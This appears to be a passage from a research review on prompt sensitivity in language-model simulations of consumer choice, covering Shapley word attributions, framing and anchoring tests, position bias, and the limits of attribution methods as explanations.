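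The results for Gemma 4 12B show why swapping the offers is useful. Asking only the second question would show the intended effect in 783 wordings, while asking only the first would show the opposite effect in 1,001. In both cases the cue moved the score toward "B", whichever flight that letter stood for. The model may be responding to where the phrase appears rather than to what it says about the price.

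For Gemma 4 31B, the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. In the original version of the second question, the cue multiplied the odds in favour of the more expensive flight by about 300,000 (a change of 12.62 log-odds). The average change over all wordings was 2.62 log-odds, a factor of about 14. The cue shifted the odds in the intended direction in 243 wordings.

The phrase "as much as" is also a weak test of framing. "Costs as much as $350" can mean "costs up to $350", so the flight might be cheaper than $350. If so, the cue changes the price information as well as its presentation, and a shift toward the more expensive flight would be reasonable. The phrase also reads awkwardly in the half of the wordings that replace "costs" with "is priced at", giving "is priced at as much as $350". A better cue would state the price unambiguously and fit into every wording.

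### The cue's credit among the words

The 2024 version took the credit of "only" as support for a framing effect. In 2026, Mohammadi also ran the word game on questions containing the cue, with "only" as a fiftieth piece, and the credit sometimes had the wrong sign. On the running question, Gemma 4 12B gave "only" a credit of 0.31 toward the cheaper flight, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding the word to the complete question moved the score 1.00 away from the cheaper flight, and the shift was in that direction in 994 wordings.

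Gemma 4 31B shows a similar conflict when the offers are swapped. The word "only" received a credit of 0.80 toward the cheaper flight (standard error 0.11), but its effect in the complete question was 3.37 against that flight.

Sampling more word orders wouldn't resolve either conflict, because the Shapley calculation mostly measures the effect of adding "only" to partial prompts, including many that lack the price. A researcher who wants to know how the cue affects a customer's simulated choice needs to measure its effect in complete questions.

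### Describing the respondent

Mohammadi also tested three descriptions of the customer the model should imitate. He put them in the system message, a text that comes before the question and sets the model's role:

- The generic description is "You are a consumer."
- The price-conscious description calls the respondent a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying.
- The detailed description adds that this person is 35, works full time as an accountant and travels a few times a year.

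The generic description contains no information about preferences, but it lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight in the running question from 0.915 to 0.562. That change, −2.1 in log-odds, is about as large as the one produced by five blank lines. In the word game, the sentence received only about 1% of the credit.

The choice of baseline is one reason the credit is small. Removing the description in the word game replaces its four words with underscores, so the prompt still has a system message. The figure of 0.915 comes from a prompt with no system message. If having any system message causes part of the drop, the credit for "You are a consumer" excludes that part.

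Averaging over partial prompts also affects the sentence's Shapley value, as it did for the $350 price. Even if adding the sentence to an otherwise complete prompt had the full effect of −2.1, this would contribute only −0.04 to that value.

A description can even receive zero credit while changing how the model treats every fact. Suppose Flight A's lower price adds 3 to the score and its longer travel time subtracts 3. Adding a description doubles both effects, but the description has no effect by itself. The complete prompt scores zero with or without it. Pieces share equally in whatever they produce together, so the description receives 3/2 from the price and −3/2 from the travel time, which sum to zero. The price's credit rises from 3 to 4.5, and the travel time's falls from −3 to −4.5. If the two flights took equally long, the same description would raise the score from 3 to 6.

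Mohammadi's estimates of willingness to pay show the effect of the descriptions more clearly because they combine all sixteen flight questions. The estimates are in dollars per hour saved, and the rest of the question kept its original wording.

| Model | No description | "You are a consumer." | Price-conscious | Detailed | Price-conscious description's median share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
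| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $53.45 | $30.84 | $34.21 | 5.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $57.30 | $46.45 | $47.14 | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $59.40 | $25.33 | $26.56 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $52.42 | $24.83 | $26.26 | 7.0% |

The price-conscious description roughly halved the Gemma models' willingness to pay, although it received no more than 7% of the credit in the median question. The drop also survived rewording. Mohammadi combined the six formatting edits with changes to two phrases in the description, such as "cost-conscious" for "budget-conscious", to make 256 versions. For Qwen and both Gemma models, the highest estimate from these versions was far below the lowest estimate from the 64 layouts without a description. For Muse Glimmer, the two ranges overlapped.

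The description gives new information about the customer, who should indeed pay less to save time, so this is not a framing effect. It is still a useful comparison for the two cues, because the same models that responded erratically or backwards to "only" responded in the right direction to a plain statement about the customer, three of them consistently. A model that fails a framing test therefore doesn't necessarily ignore the meaning of its prompt.

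The descriptions also raised the attribute share. For Gemma 4 12B, the median rose from 26.3% without a description to 33.7% with the generic one and 40.8% with the price-conscious one. But the generic description, "You are a consumer", made the model's estimate of willingness to pay more sensitive to formatting, nearly doubling its standard deviation across the 64 layouts from $2.08 to $3.98. This is a reason not to add the sentence to every survey just to raise the attribute share.

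### Anchoring and other biases

Researchers have applied similar attribution methods to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, and gave higher answers after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10.

Findings on anchoring in language models vary, as they do for framing. Mohammadi's 2024 review reports that Shaki and colleagues found several human-like effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) describes later studies that found anchoring in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and notes that most of this evidence comes from the models' written answers. Valencia-Clavijo instead measured the probabilities in six small open models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B.

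Each of his prompts has three sentences. The first reports that a roulette wheel landed on a number, the second asks whether the true percentage is larger or smaller than that number, and the third asks for a best guess. For each whole percentage i from 0 to 100, he computed the probability of that answer and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The expected answer is then

$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

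If anchoring occurs, E should be higher after the high number than after the low one. He asked the original question and also asked about other groups of countries, such as those in Asia or the European Union. One set of prompts used 10 and 65 throughout, and another used other pairs 55 apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. He left the original question out of the overall rankings because the models might have seen the famous experiment in training.

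For the attribution, he divided the prompt into four pieces: the scene, the comparison, the request for a guess and the anchor number. Four pieces form only 16 coalitions, so he could score them all. The number appears in each of the first two sentences but counts as one piece, which avoids the problem of duplicates. The credits are Banzhaf values, so they need not add up to the total.

In most cases, the high number raised the expected answer, though the size of the increase varied widely between models. The anchor's Shapley value did not always move in the same direction as the answer. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that an anchored answer does not necessarily mean a larger contribution from the anchor.

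Part of this mismatch may come from how he summarises the credits. The anchor gets a separate credit for each possible answer, and he compares the average over all answers. Suppose the high number adds 1 to the log-probability of every answer above 50% and subtracts 1 from every answer below it. The expected answer rises sharply, but the average change is zero. His main significance test has the same weakness, because it checks whether the average log-probability changed rather than whether the expected answer did. It could give a significant result for an anchor that makes all percentages more likely as replies without favouring high ones.

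The design shows that the shift isn't confined to one famous question or one pair of numbers. But every prompt follows the same three-sentence template, so it is still unknown whether the shift would survive rewording.

Shaikh and colleagues tested anchoring in larger models with a few handwritten prompts. In one, they asked for the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar, mentioned that a friend had guessed 750, and offered the choices 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The model chose 800. The option "C) 800" received the most credit, followed by "750", which suggests that the friend's guess influenced the answer. But the friend may have seen the jar, so the guess is also evidence, unlike a number from a roulette wheel, and choosing the nearest option could be sensible.

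In another prompt, Shaikh and colleagues asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "barrier". The leading models they tested answered 2 instead of the correct 3. When the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered 3, and "4" had the second-largest credit. Shaikh and colleagues call this anchoring, since the answer moved toward 4. They also suggest that the friend's claim led the models to reconsider the count. This is a different explanation, but it would also give "4" a large credit. Changing the friend's claim to 1 would help separate the two, because anchoring should then lower the answer, while a more careful count should still give 3.

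## Why small words and layout can move an answer

Mohammadi's tests show that wording can change an answer, but not why. He notes that the tests don't establish whether a response comes from a model's architecture, its training data or the way it splits text into tokens. Research on other models suggests several causes, which may all operate at once. Small words and layout may name the permitted answers, hold information about the text before them, change what the model infers about unstated facts, or affect how the other words combine.

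### Letters and positions

The flight question needs its instruction, "Answer with a single letter, A or B.", which gets more of Muse Glimmer's credit than any other part. Within it, the final "B." is the piece with the most credit. When Mohammadi restored only that piece to the row of underscores, the score fell by 4.94, which multiplies the odds of answering "B" by about 140. The model may just be repeating "B", since it is then the only letter in the prompt.

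If so, restoring just the "A" from the instruction should favour "A" about as strongly, but it only doubled the odds. A lone "A" could also be the English article, which might explain the difference. The effects of removing words are harder to reconcile with simple repetition. The table shows these effects as the probability of "A" when an underscore replaces one word of the complete question.

| Word replaced | Score | Probability of "A" |
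|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| "A" | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| "or" | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| "B." | 1.75 | 0.85 |

Removing "B." favours "A", as repetition predicts, but removing "A" also favours "A", possibly because "_ or B." looks like a blank that "A" would obviously fill. The largest effect comes from "or", which names no answer. Part of the instruction's credit may therefore reflect the model's response to damaged instructions.

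A model may also favour a letter or a position regardless of what the options say. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes. A model may favour a letter because it is more common in text, or the last option because it is the most recent. When the experiment moved the correct answer to each of four positions, some models tended to avoid option D. The experiment can't separate the two causes because option D was always last.

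The flight question has the same problem, since "B" labels the second flight and is also the last letter in the instruction. Listing Flight B above Flight A would help separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. In four of the sixteen flight questions, the two flights are identical, so any nonzero score on those must come from something other than the prices and travel times.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, depended on the letter of the correct answer. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias in almost all of them. Adding five solved examples also reduced it in most models, but increased it in three, including DeepSeek-V3.2. The correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed,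 so some of the bias can come from the prompt.

Mohammadi switched reasoning off, or set it to its lowest level for Muse Glimmer, so that the first token would be the answer. His results may therefore overstate how much letters matter to a model that reasons first.

Larger models don't necessarily have less bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and found that the models placed the correct answers unevenly, often under "A" in mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model placed them less evenly than Mistral 7B did. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, so this is only indirect evidence about simulated choices.

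More direct evidence comes from changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. It identified a few patterns in the activations that encode the position of the selected answer, then removed them. This eliminated much of the position bias in some models. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points, while another model's barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

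A fixed preference for "B" can't explain the effects of blank lines or invisible characters, which leave the letters and their order unchanged. Either the preference varies with the layout, or something else is involved.

### Information held at punctuation

A model updates the activations in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. The model computes its answer from the activation of the last token, so information about the $200 price has to reach that token, either directly or through tokens in between, possibly including the comma after the price.

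In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much information each token holds about the text before it. They combined one token's activations from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. On Wikipedia passages, reconstruction worked best from articles and other determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. The pattern held across models from three families.

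This shows that a trained decoder can extract the information, but not that the original model uses it. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore also deleted small words and punctuation from test questions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MMLU and on BABILong-4k, a test that scatters a few relevant facts through a long text.

| Deleted | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
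| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Function words and punctuation | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Deleting function words lowered accuracy the most, but words such as "in" and "on" also carry meaning for a human reader. The last row is a better check because GPT-4o was supposed to keep any word whose deletion would change the meaning. Accuracy still fell by nearly three points on both tests. However, GPT-4o may have misjudged some deletions, and the unusual wording of the shortened text could itself have lowered accuracy. The drop is consistent with the model holding information at small words, but it doesn't show where the model held it.

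In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed the activations instead of the text. They trained small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the activations of full stops and question marks to zero in one layer at a time, and counted the punctuation as necessary in that layer if accuracy collapsed. In a second test, they set everything except the punctuation to zero, and counted the punctuation as sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

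Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, but in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result also has a simpler explanation, because in the late layers the effect came from the question mark that ends the prompt, and a model of this kind normally computes its answer from the last token, whatever it is.

Swapping activations at a full stop in the middle of the prompt avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. If the full stop holds a summary of its sentence, the model should answer as though the prompt had said that Ben is purple. DeepSeek gave the expected answer about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at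 layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma.

So a full stop can carry information about its sentence in some models, though apparently not in all. A researcher could apply the same test to the flight question by running it with two different prices for Flight A and swapping the activations at the line break after that flight. If the answer followed the swapped activation, the line break would be carrying information about the price. That result still wouldn't explain why changing the layout disturbs that information enough to alter the answer.

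### Attention to the first token

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every available token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Many heads give a large share to the first token of the sequence, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. Attention weights therefore may not show which tokens matter, even though they seem to be an easier way to find out.

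A token can have a large weight but little influence, because the head multiplies the weight by another list of numbers, called the token's value. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and a price a weight of 0.1. If their values have sizes 0.1 and 2, the first token contributes 0.08 and the price contributes 0.2.

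Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that the attention sink prevents over-mixing, in which tokens absorb so much information from each other across layers that their activations become too alike. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add. Putting most of that weight on a token with small values adds little to the head's output.

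The first token suits this role because tokens can receive information only from themselves and from earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that all later tokens can attend to the first one, but it receives no information from them. In the flight question, the first token belongs to the chat format. Its activation is the same whatever the flights cost, so unlike a comma after a price, it can't store anything about the flights.

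The sink may still affect the answer indirectly. If its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight left for the other tokens doubles. A blank line could conceivably cause such a shift, but Mohammadi measured only the models' outputs, so we can't test this with his data. Researchers also disagree about how passive the sink is. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, and more recent work in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

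### Inferences about unstated facts

A change of wording can also alter a model's assumptions about details the prompt leaves out. In a 2025 revision of *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), Gui and Toubia gave GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and asked what the customer had paid last time. They varied the current price from zero to twice the normal level for 40 products. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product and a longer time until expiry.

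These are sensible guesses about real shops, where expensive products tend to have expensive rivals, but they are a problem in an experiment that is supposed to change only one price. When Gui and Toubia asked 991 people the same purchase questions, demand fell as prices rose. The model's simulated demand first rose and then fell, even excluding the price of zero.

Stating the missing facts helps only up to a point. When the prompt fixed the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers are less attentive and also care about more than price. In another test, Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse, possibly because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

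They attribute the problem to an ambiguous question. With "The product is priced at $5", the question could be about what customers do when a researcher sets the price to $5, or what they do in shops where it happens to cost $5. They address this by telling the model that the price is random. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the average error in the predicted purchase probability from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. The improvement ranged from 1% to over 60% across the models they tested. But the new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's answer instead of as the customer, which may explain some of the improvement.

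The flight question includes both prices, so the model doesn't have to infer the competitor's. It may still infer that a five-hour flight from Chicago to Atlanta has a stopover, or that the $350 airline offers better service. Some changes in wording could lead to similar inferences. "Is priced at" may suggest a list price, while "costs" suggests what the customer pays. Even "You are a consumer" could matter because it indicates that the answer should be a customer's and not an assistant's, which might help explain its large effect on Gemma 4 12B.

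This explanation works less well for characters without meaning. An invisible character might suggest that the text was copied from a web page, but it is hard to see why four of them would favour Flight A while five favour neither flight.

### Interactions between words

Layout can also change an answer by changing how the other words act together. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this in 50 open models. Their main calculation finds how much of the score requires a particular set of words S to be present together:

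$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

The formula takes the score with all the words in S present and subtracts the part that smaller sets of those words already produce. In the earlier three-piece prompt, the interaction of the instruction, the price and "costs" is 4 − 2 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so two points of the score required all three pieces.

Qin and colleagues treated the words in multiple-choice questions and their options as pieces, and left the surrounding template, such as "Answers:" and the option letters, in place as background. They then made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and recalculated the interactions. For a question asking which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

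When changing the template altered the model's answer, about half of the important interactions changed sign. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size, and the rest kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, which can happen when their changes cancel out.

To compare models, Qin and colleagues divided the change in each interaction by the interaction's average size under the two templates. This index is 0 if nothing changes and at most 2. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Even 1.27 is high, since an interaction that keeps its sign has to grow or shrink about 4.5-fold to reach it.

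Larger models had lower values than smaller ones from the same series, and models trained to follow instructions usually had lower values than their base versions. Models that use all their parameters for every token were more stable than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A change of template might send the same words through different parts. Adding solved examples to the prompt also helped, and the first example gave most of the benefit. In a choice study, though, solved examples can also introduce a preference for a letter.

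Interactions among many words were the least stable, and the four factors improved their stability least. Arithmetic may account for part of this pattern. An interaction of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if each score has a small independent error, the error in the interaction is 32 times as large. Complex interactions could therefore look unstable even if the model processes them much as before.

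The interactions also add up to the score by construction, so any change in the score must appear in at least one of them. They show where the change appears, but not what inside the model caused it. Still, the results fit Mohammadi's finding that the ten edits weakened the effect of a price increase on Muse Glimmer's score. In both studies, changing the presentation altered the effect of words that stayed the same.

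### Whether "noise" is the right word

Mohammadi uses "token noise" for an answer's dependence on tokens that do not change the choice being offered. The term fits invisible characters better than it fits an instruction or a comma. Mohammadi says that the credit given to an instruction is not an error. A human reader learns nothing about a price from the comma after it, but inside some models the comma may carry information about that price. The comma's credit could then partly reflect the flights, although the attribute share counts all of it as presentation.

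The models' responses to wording are largely repeatable, and some shift the answer in the same direction every time, so "noise" is also misleading if it means random variation that averages out. Averaging over many wordings would reduce effects that differ between them, but not a steady preference for "B". Swapping the two flights, as in the framing tests, would address that preference better.

A model's dependence on punctuation can still be a problem when the punctuation has a useful function inside the model. Suppose the model uses a comma to pass information about the price to the answer. Replacing the comma with a semicolon shouldn't change which flight the model chooses, because it wouldn't change a customer's choice. If it does, the researcher can't interpret the model's choice as a preference between the flights, even if they can fully explain how the model made it.

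## Judging an attribution as an explanation

In Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the $200 price of Flight A has a Shapley value of 0.19, its average effect on the score over the sampled orders. The number describes one model's score for one prompt, under one choice of pieces and baseline. A reader could easily take it as evidence for something stronger:

- Removing "$200" from the question would lower the score by 0.19.
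- The model reasoned from the $200 price when it chose a flight.
- The price has about the same influence in other prompts.

None of these follows from the credit, and for this word the claim about removal is false.

### Credits and removal effects

Mohammadi replaced one word at a time in the complete question with an underscore and measured how the score changed. Replacing "$200" lowers the score by 1.88, about ten times its Shapley value. The table compares the two measures for the four product facts and the four other words with the most credit. Positive numbers favour Flight A.

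| Piece | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "B:" before the second flight | −0.95 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | −1.13 |

All four facts have much larger removal effects than Shapley values. The sizes of all 49 removal effects add up to about 31, and the facts account for about a quarter of that total, compared with 11.2% of the Shapley credit. On average, a fact's removal effect is nearly four times that of any other piece, but its Shapley value is only about 1.4 times as large.

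The removal effects are the better evidence of whether the answer to the finished question depends on the prices, because they are measured by removing words from that question. They still don't show what a different price would do. Raising Flight A's price from $200 to $350 lowered the score by 3.25, more than removing the price did.

The models' choices also show that they respond to the facts. In ten of the sixteen flight questions, one flight is better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models preferred the better flight every time. The models' smallest margins ranged from 2.38 log-odds for Muse Glimmer to 24.10 for Gemma 4 31B.

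Mohammadi compared the measures for every model and product, taking the median over the sixteen questions for each. The next table, which includes the edit game, gives the range of those medians.

| Shapley values of | Compared with | Same sign | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Removal effects | 66–89% | 0.46–0.62 |
| Words | Alone effects | 49–88% | 0.10–0.51 |
| Edits | Removal effects | 76–100% | 0.61–0.87 |
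| Edits | Alone effects | 70–100% | 0.59–0.81 |

A word's credit is only a modest guide to the effect of removing it. Without Qwen, the two have the same sign 66% to 78% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. The highest figures come from Qwen, but they rest on only eight or nine words per question. Mohammadi counted about four fifths of Qwen's word comparisons as zero because they fell within its scoring error.

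Shapley values match removal effects better for edits than for words, partly because there are fewer edits. With ten edits, the removal effect makes up a tenth of the Shapley average, compared with one forty-ninth in the word game. The edit game also has no placeholders, so its averages cover only complete questions.

### Duplicates and cancellation

Small invented examples show how the measures can differ. Suppose two words each raise the score by 2, but the two together also raise it by only 2. Each word adds 2 when it comes before the other and nothing when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 1. Yet removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, as with the two right gloves.

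Now suppose the score rises by 2 only when both words are present. Each word still receives a credit of 1, but removing either one lowers the score by 2. We therefore can't tell from a credit of 1 whether removing the word would lower the score.

An edit that can reverse the answer can also receive zero credit, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, a question might score −1 with no edits, 1 with either of two edits alone, and −1 with both. Each edit adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes second, so its average contribution is zero.

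| Case | Score with neither, one, both | Alone effect | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either word is enough | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both words are necessary | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Effects cancel | −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

People do read a zero credit as no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials which concluded that criteria for admitting patients had no effect on the study's measure of survival when their Shapley values were close to zero. That may be true, but the credits alone can't establish it.

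Mohammadi addresses this by reporting the alone effect and the removal effect beside every Shapley value. Together, the three values distinguish the four cases, but they aren't enough in general. Suppose a word adds 2 when only X is present, subtracts 2 when only Y is present, and has no effect when both or neither are present. Its alone effect, Shapley value and removal effect are all zero, just as they would be for a word that never has any effect.

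### Other wordings and other models

An attribution for one prompt can also be a poor predictor of the attribution for a similar prompt. When Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200, the price's credit for Muse Glimmer's answer fell from 0.19 to 0.07. The standard error of the change was 0.03, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The extra word also added an underscore to the baseline, which may explain part of the fall.

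Changing the model also changes the word credits substantially. For the same flight questions, the median rank correlation between two models' credits ranged from 0.22 to 0.57, depending on the pair.

Mohammadi gives two invented examples of why word credits are a poor guide to the effects of rewording. In one, suppose the facts add 1 to the score and the surrounding words add nothing when they replace the underscores. The facts get all the credit, so the attribute share is 100%, but a synonym not included in the game could still change the score by 5.

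In the other example, the score is −9 whenever the surrounding words are missing. When they are present, in either of two wordings, the score is 0 without the facts and 1 with them. The facts receive 0.5 and the surrounding words 9.5, so the attribute share is 5%. Yet switching between the two wordings does not change the score.

So a high attribute share doesn't show that an answer would survive rewording, and a low one doesn't show that it would change.

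### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Shapley values can be no better than random guessing for questions about small changes, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would help them get a loan. Their theorem covers any attribution method whose credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, as long as each credit depends only on that feature's own part of the model when features don't interact.

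For example, suppose a model's only feature is credit score, and it predicts a 0.3 probability of getting a loan at the baseline score of 600 and 0.5 at the applicant's score of 700. The feature's attribution must be 0.2 whether the probability rises or falls at 710, so the applicant can't use it to find out if a slightly higher score would help.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant, there are models that follow each pattern and give the feature the same credit. Any rule for telling the patterns apart from the credits therefore satisfies

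$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a pattern when there is one, and specificity is the rate at which it reports no pattern when there is none. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both. No rule that uses only the credits can do better than random guessing for every model in the class.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The proof also assumes that the baseline includes values away from the case being explained, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, which is usually true of neural networks.

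The theorem doesn't apply to removing a word, because a word in the word game is only present or absent. But the duplicated words above show that a word's credit isn't enough to determine the effect of removing it. The theorem is more relevant to changing a price. The credit of "$200" comes from comparing it with an underscore, so it gives no information about how the model would respond to $190.

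Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution and the baseline within a certain range, the sign of the credit differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 between a quarter and a half of the time. This is one answer to the objection that the theorem describes the worst case and that the models people actually train might produce fewer such errors.

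They also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, training ten neural networks on each. For individual features, they asked whether an increase would raise the output more than a decrease, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the true answers, they varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the model. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only how the model behaves near the input being explained did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

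These were small networks, not language models, but the result is still good evidence against using a credit to predict the effect of a change the attribution didn't include.

Their remedy is to decide on the question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random inputs never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

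$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five inputs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of inputs needed rises steeply when features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. Mohammadi's advice to start with single wording changes follows the same principle.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents the theorem as an unsurprising result about highly complex models, and gives its own proof that attribution can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. That description understates the earlier work, because axⁿ − x is also a simple function. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones. In a prompt, the groups could be phrases, though the facts' share of the credit would depend strongly on how the words were grouped.

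### Disagreements about importance

Other critics argue that Shapley values can misrepresent importance even when the calculation is exact. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who found simple models whose SHAP values conflict with human intuition. Intuition is an uncertain standard, because people may mean different things by importance. If either of two words in a prompt is enough to produce the answer, one reader may call both important because each is sufficient, while another may call both unimportant because either could be removed without changing the answer.

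They also cite work showing that one version of SHAP can give a large credit to a completely irrelevant feature. That version fills gaps with likely values, so it can credit one feature's effect to another, as it would credit the price's effect to "costs". The word game avoids this by filling gaps with fixed underscores.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) tests whether Shapley values for Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, can give credit to an irrelevant feature, give none to a relevant one, or rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the answer.

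An invented alarm illustrates the first kind of failure. The alarm sounds if either of two sensors is on. Sensor 1 is on, sensor 2 is off, and the alarm is sounding. Sensor 1 alone guarantees this, so sensor 2 is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, let each coalition's score be the probability of the alarm when the missing sensors are equally likely to be on or off:

| Known readings | Probability of the alarm |
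|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| Sensor 1 is on | 1 |
| Sensor 2 is off | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

Sensor 1 receives the average of 1/4 and 1/2, which is 3/8. Sensor 2 receives the average of −1/4 and 0, which is −1/8, although it did not affect whether the alarm sounded.

To someone who hasn't seen sensor 1, learning that sensor 2 is off makes the alarm less likely, and the −1/8 reflects this. But the value is misleading if the reader wants to know which readings were enough to set off the alarm.

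A different score fixes the example. If a coalition scores 1 when its readings guarantee the alarm and 0 otherwise, sensor 1 gets all the credit and sensor 2 gets none. This score is impractical for prompts, because the researcher would have to show that no text in place of the missing words could change the answer.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that misleading credits are rather frequent in Boolean classifiers. It also cites experiments by Huang and Marques-Silva in which exact Shapley values had little or no correlation with the output of the SHAP software. It concludes that using such methods in high-risk settings will inevitably lead people to overlook important features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that studying only Boolean functions doesn't make the results less significant.

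Small functions are enough to prove that failures exist, but the frequency of those failures in truth tables is weak evidence of how often they occur in a language model's response to a prompt. The critics' strongest point is that the uniqueness proof doesn't show that Shapley values measure what a particular reader means by importance.

### Prompts unlike ordinary text

Another problem is that masked prompts are unfamiliar input. Mohammadi cites Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) for the point that a model's response to such input is an extrapolation. In the word game, this affects nearly the whole calculation, because only the last of the 50 prompts in each order is a question a researcher would ask. Half of the 50 contain fewer than half of the 49 pieces.

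Stating the placeholder and trying others are useful precautions, but neither makes the prompts more natural.

Complete questions are a better check. In the edit game, the model never responds to a row of underscores, so the objection is weak there. It still applies to credits for single words. If a word has a large credit but changing it in complete questions has little effect, the credit may come from the model's response to damaged text.

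### Testing an attribution method

Researchers often test attributions with a deletion test, which removes pieces in order of credit, largest first, and records how quickly the score changes. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the pieces in the same order. In both tests, a ranking does well if most of the change in score occurs within the first few steps.

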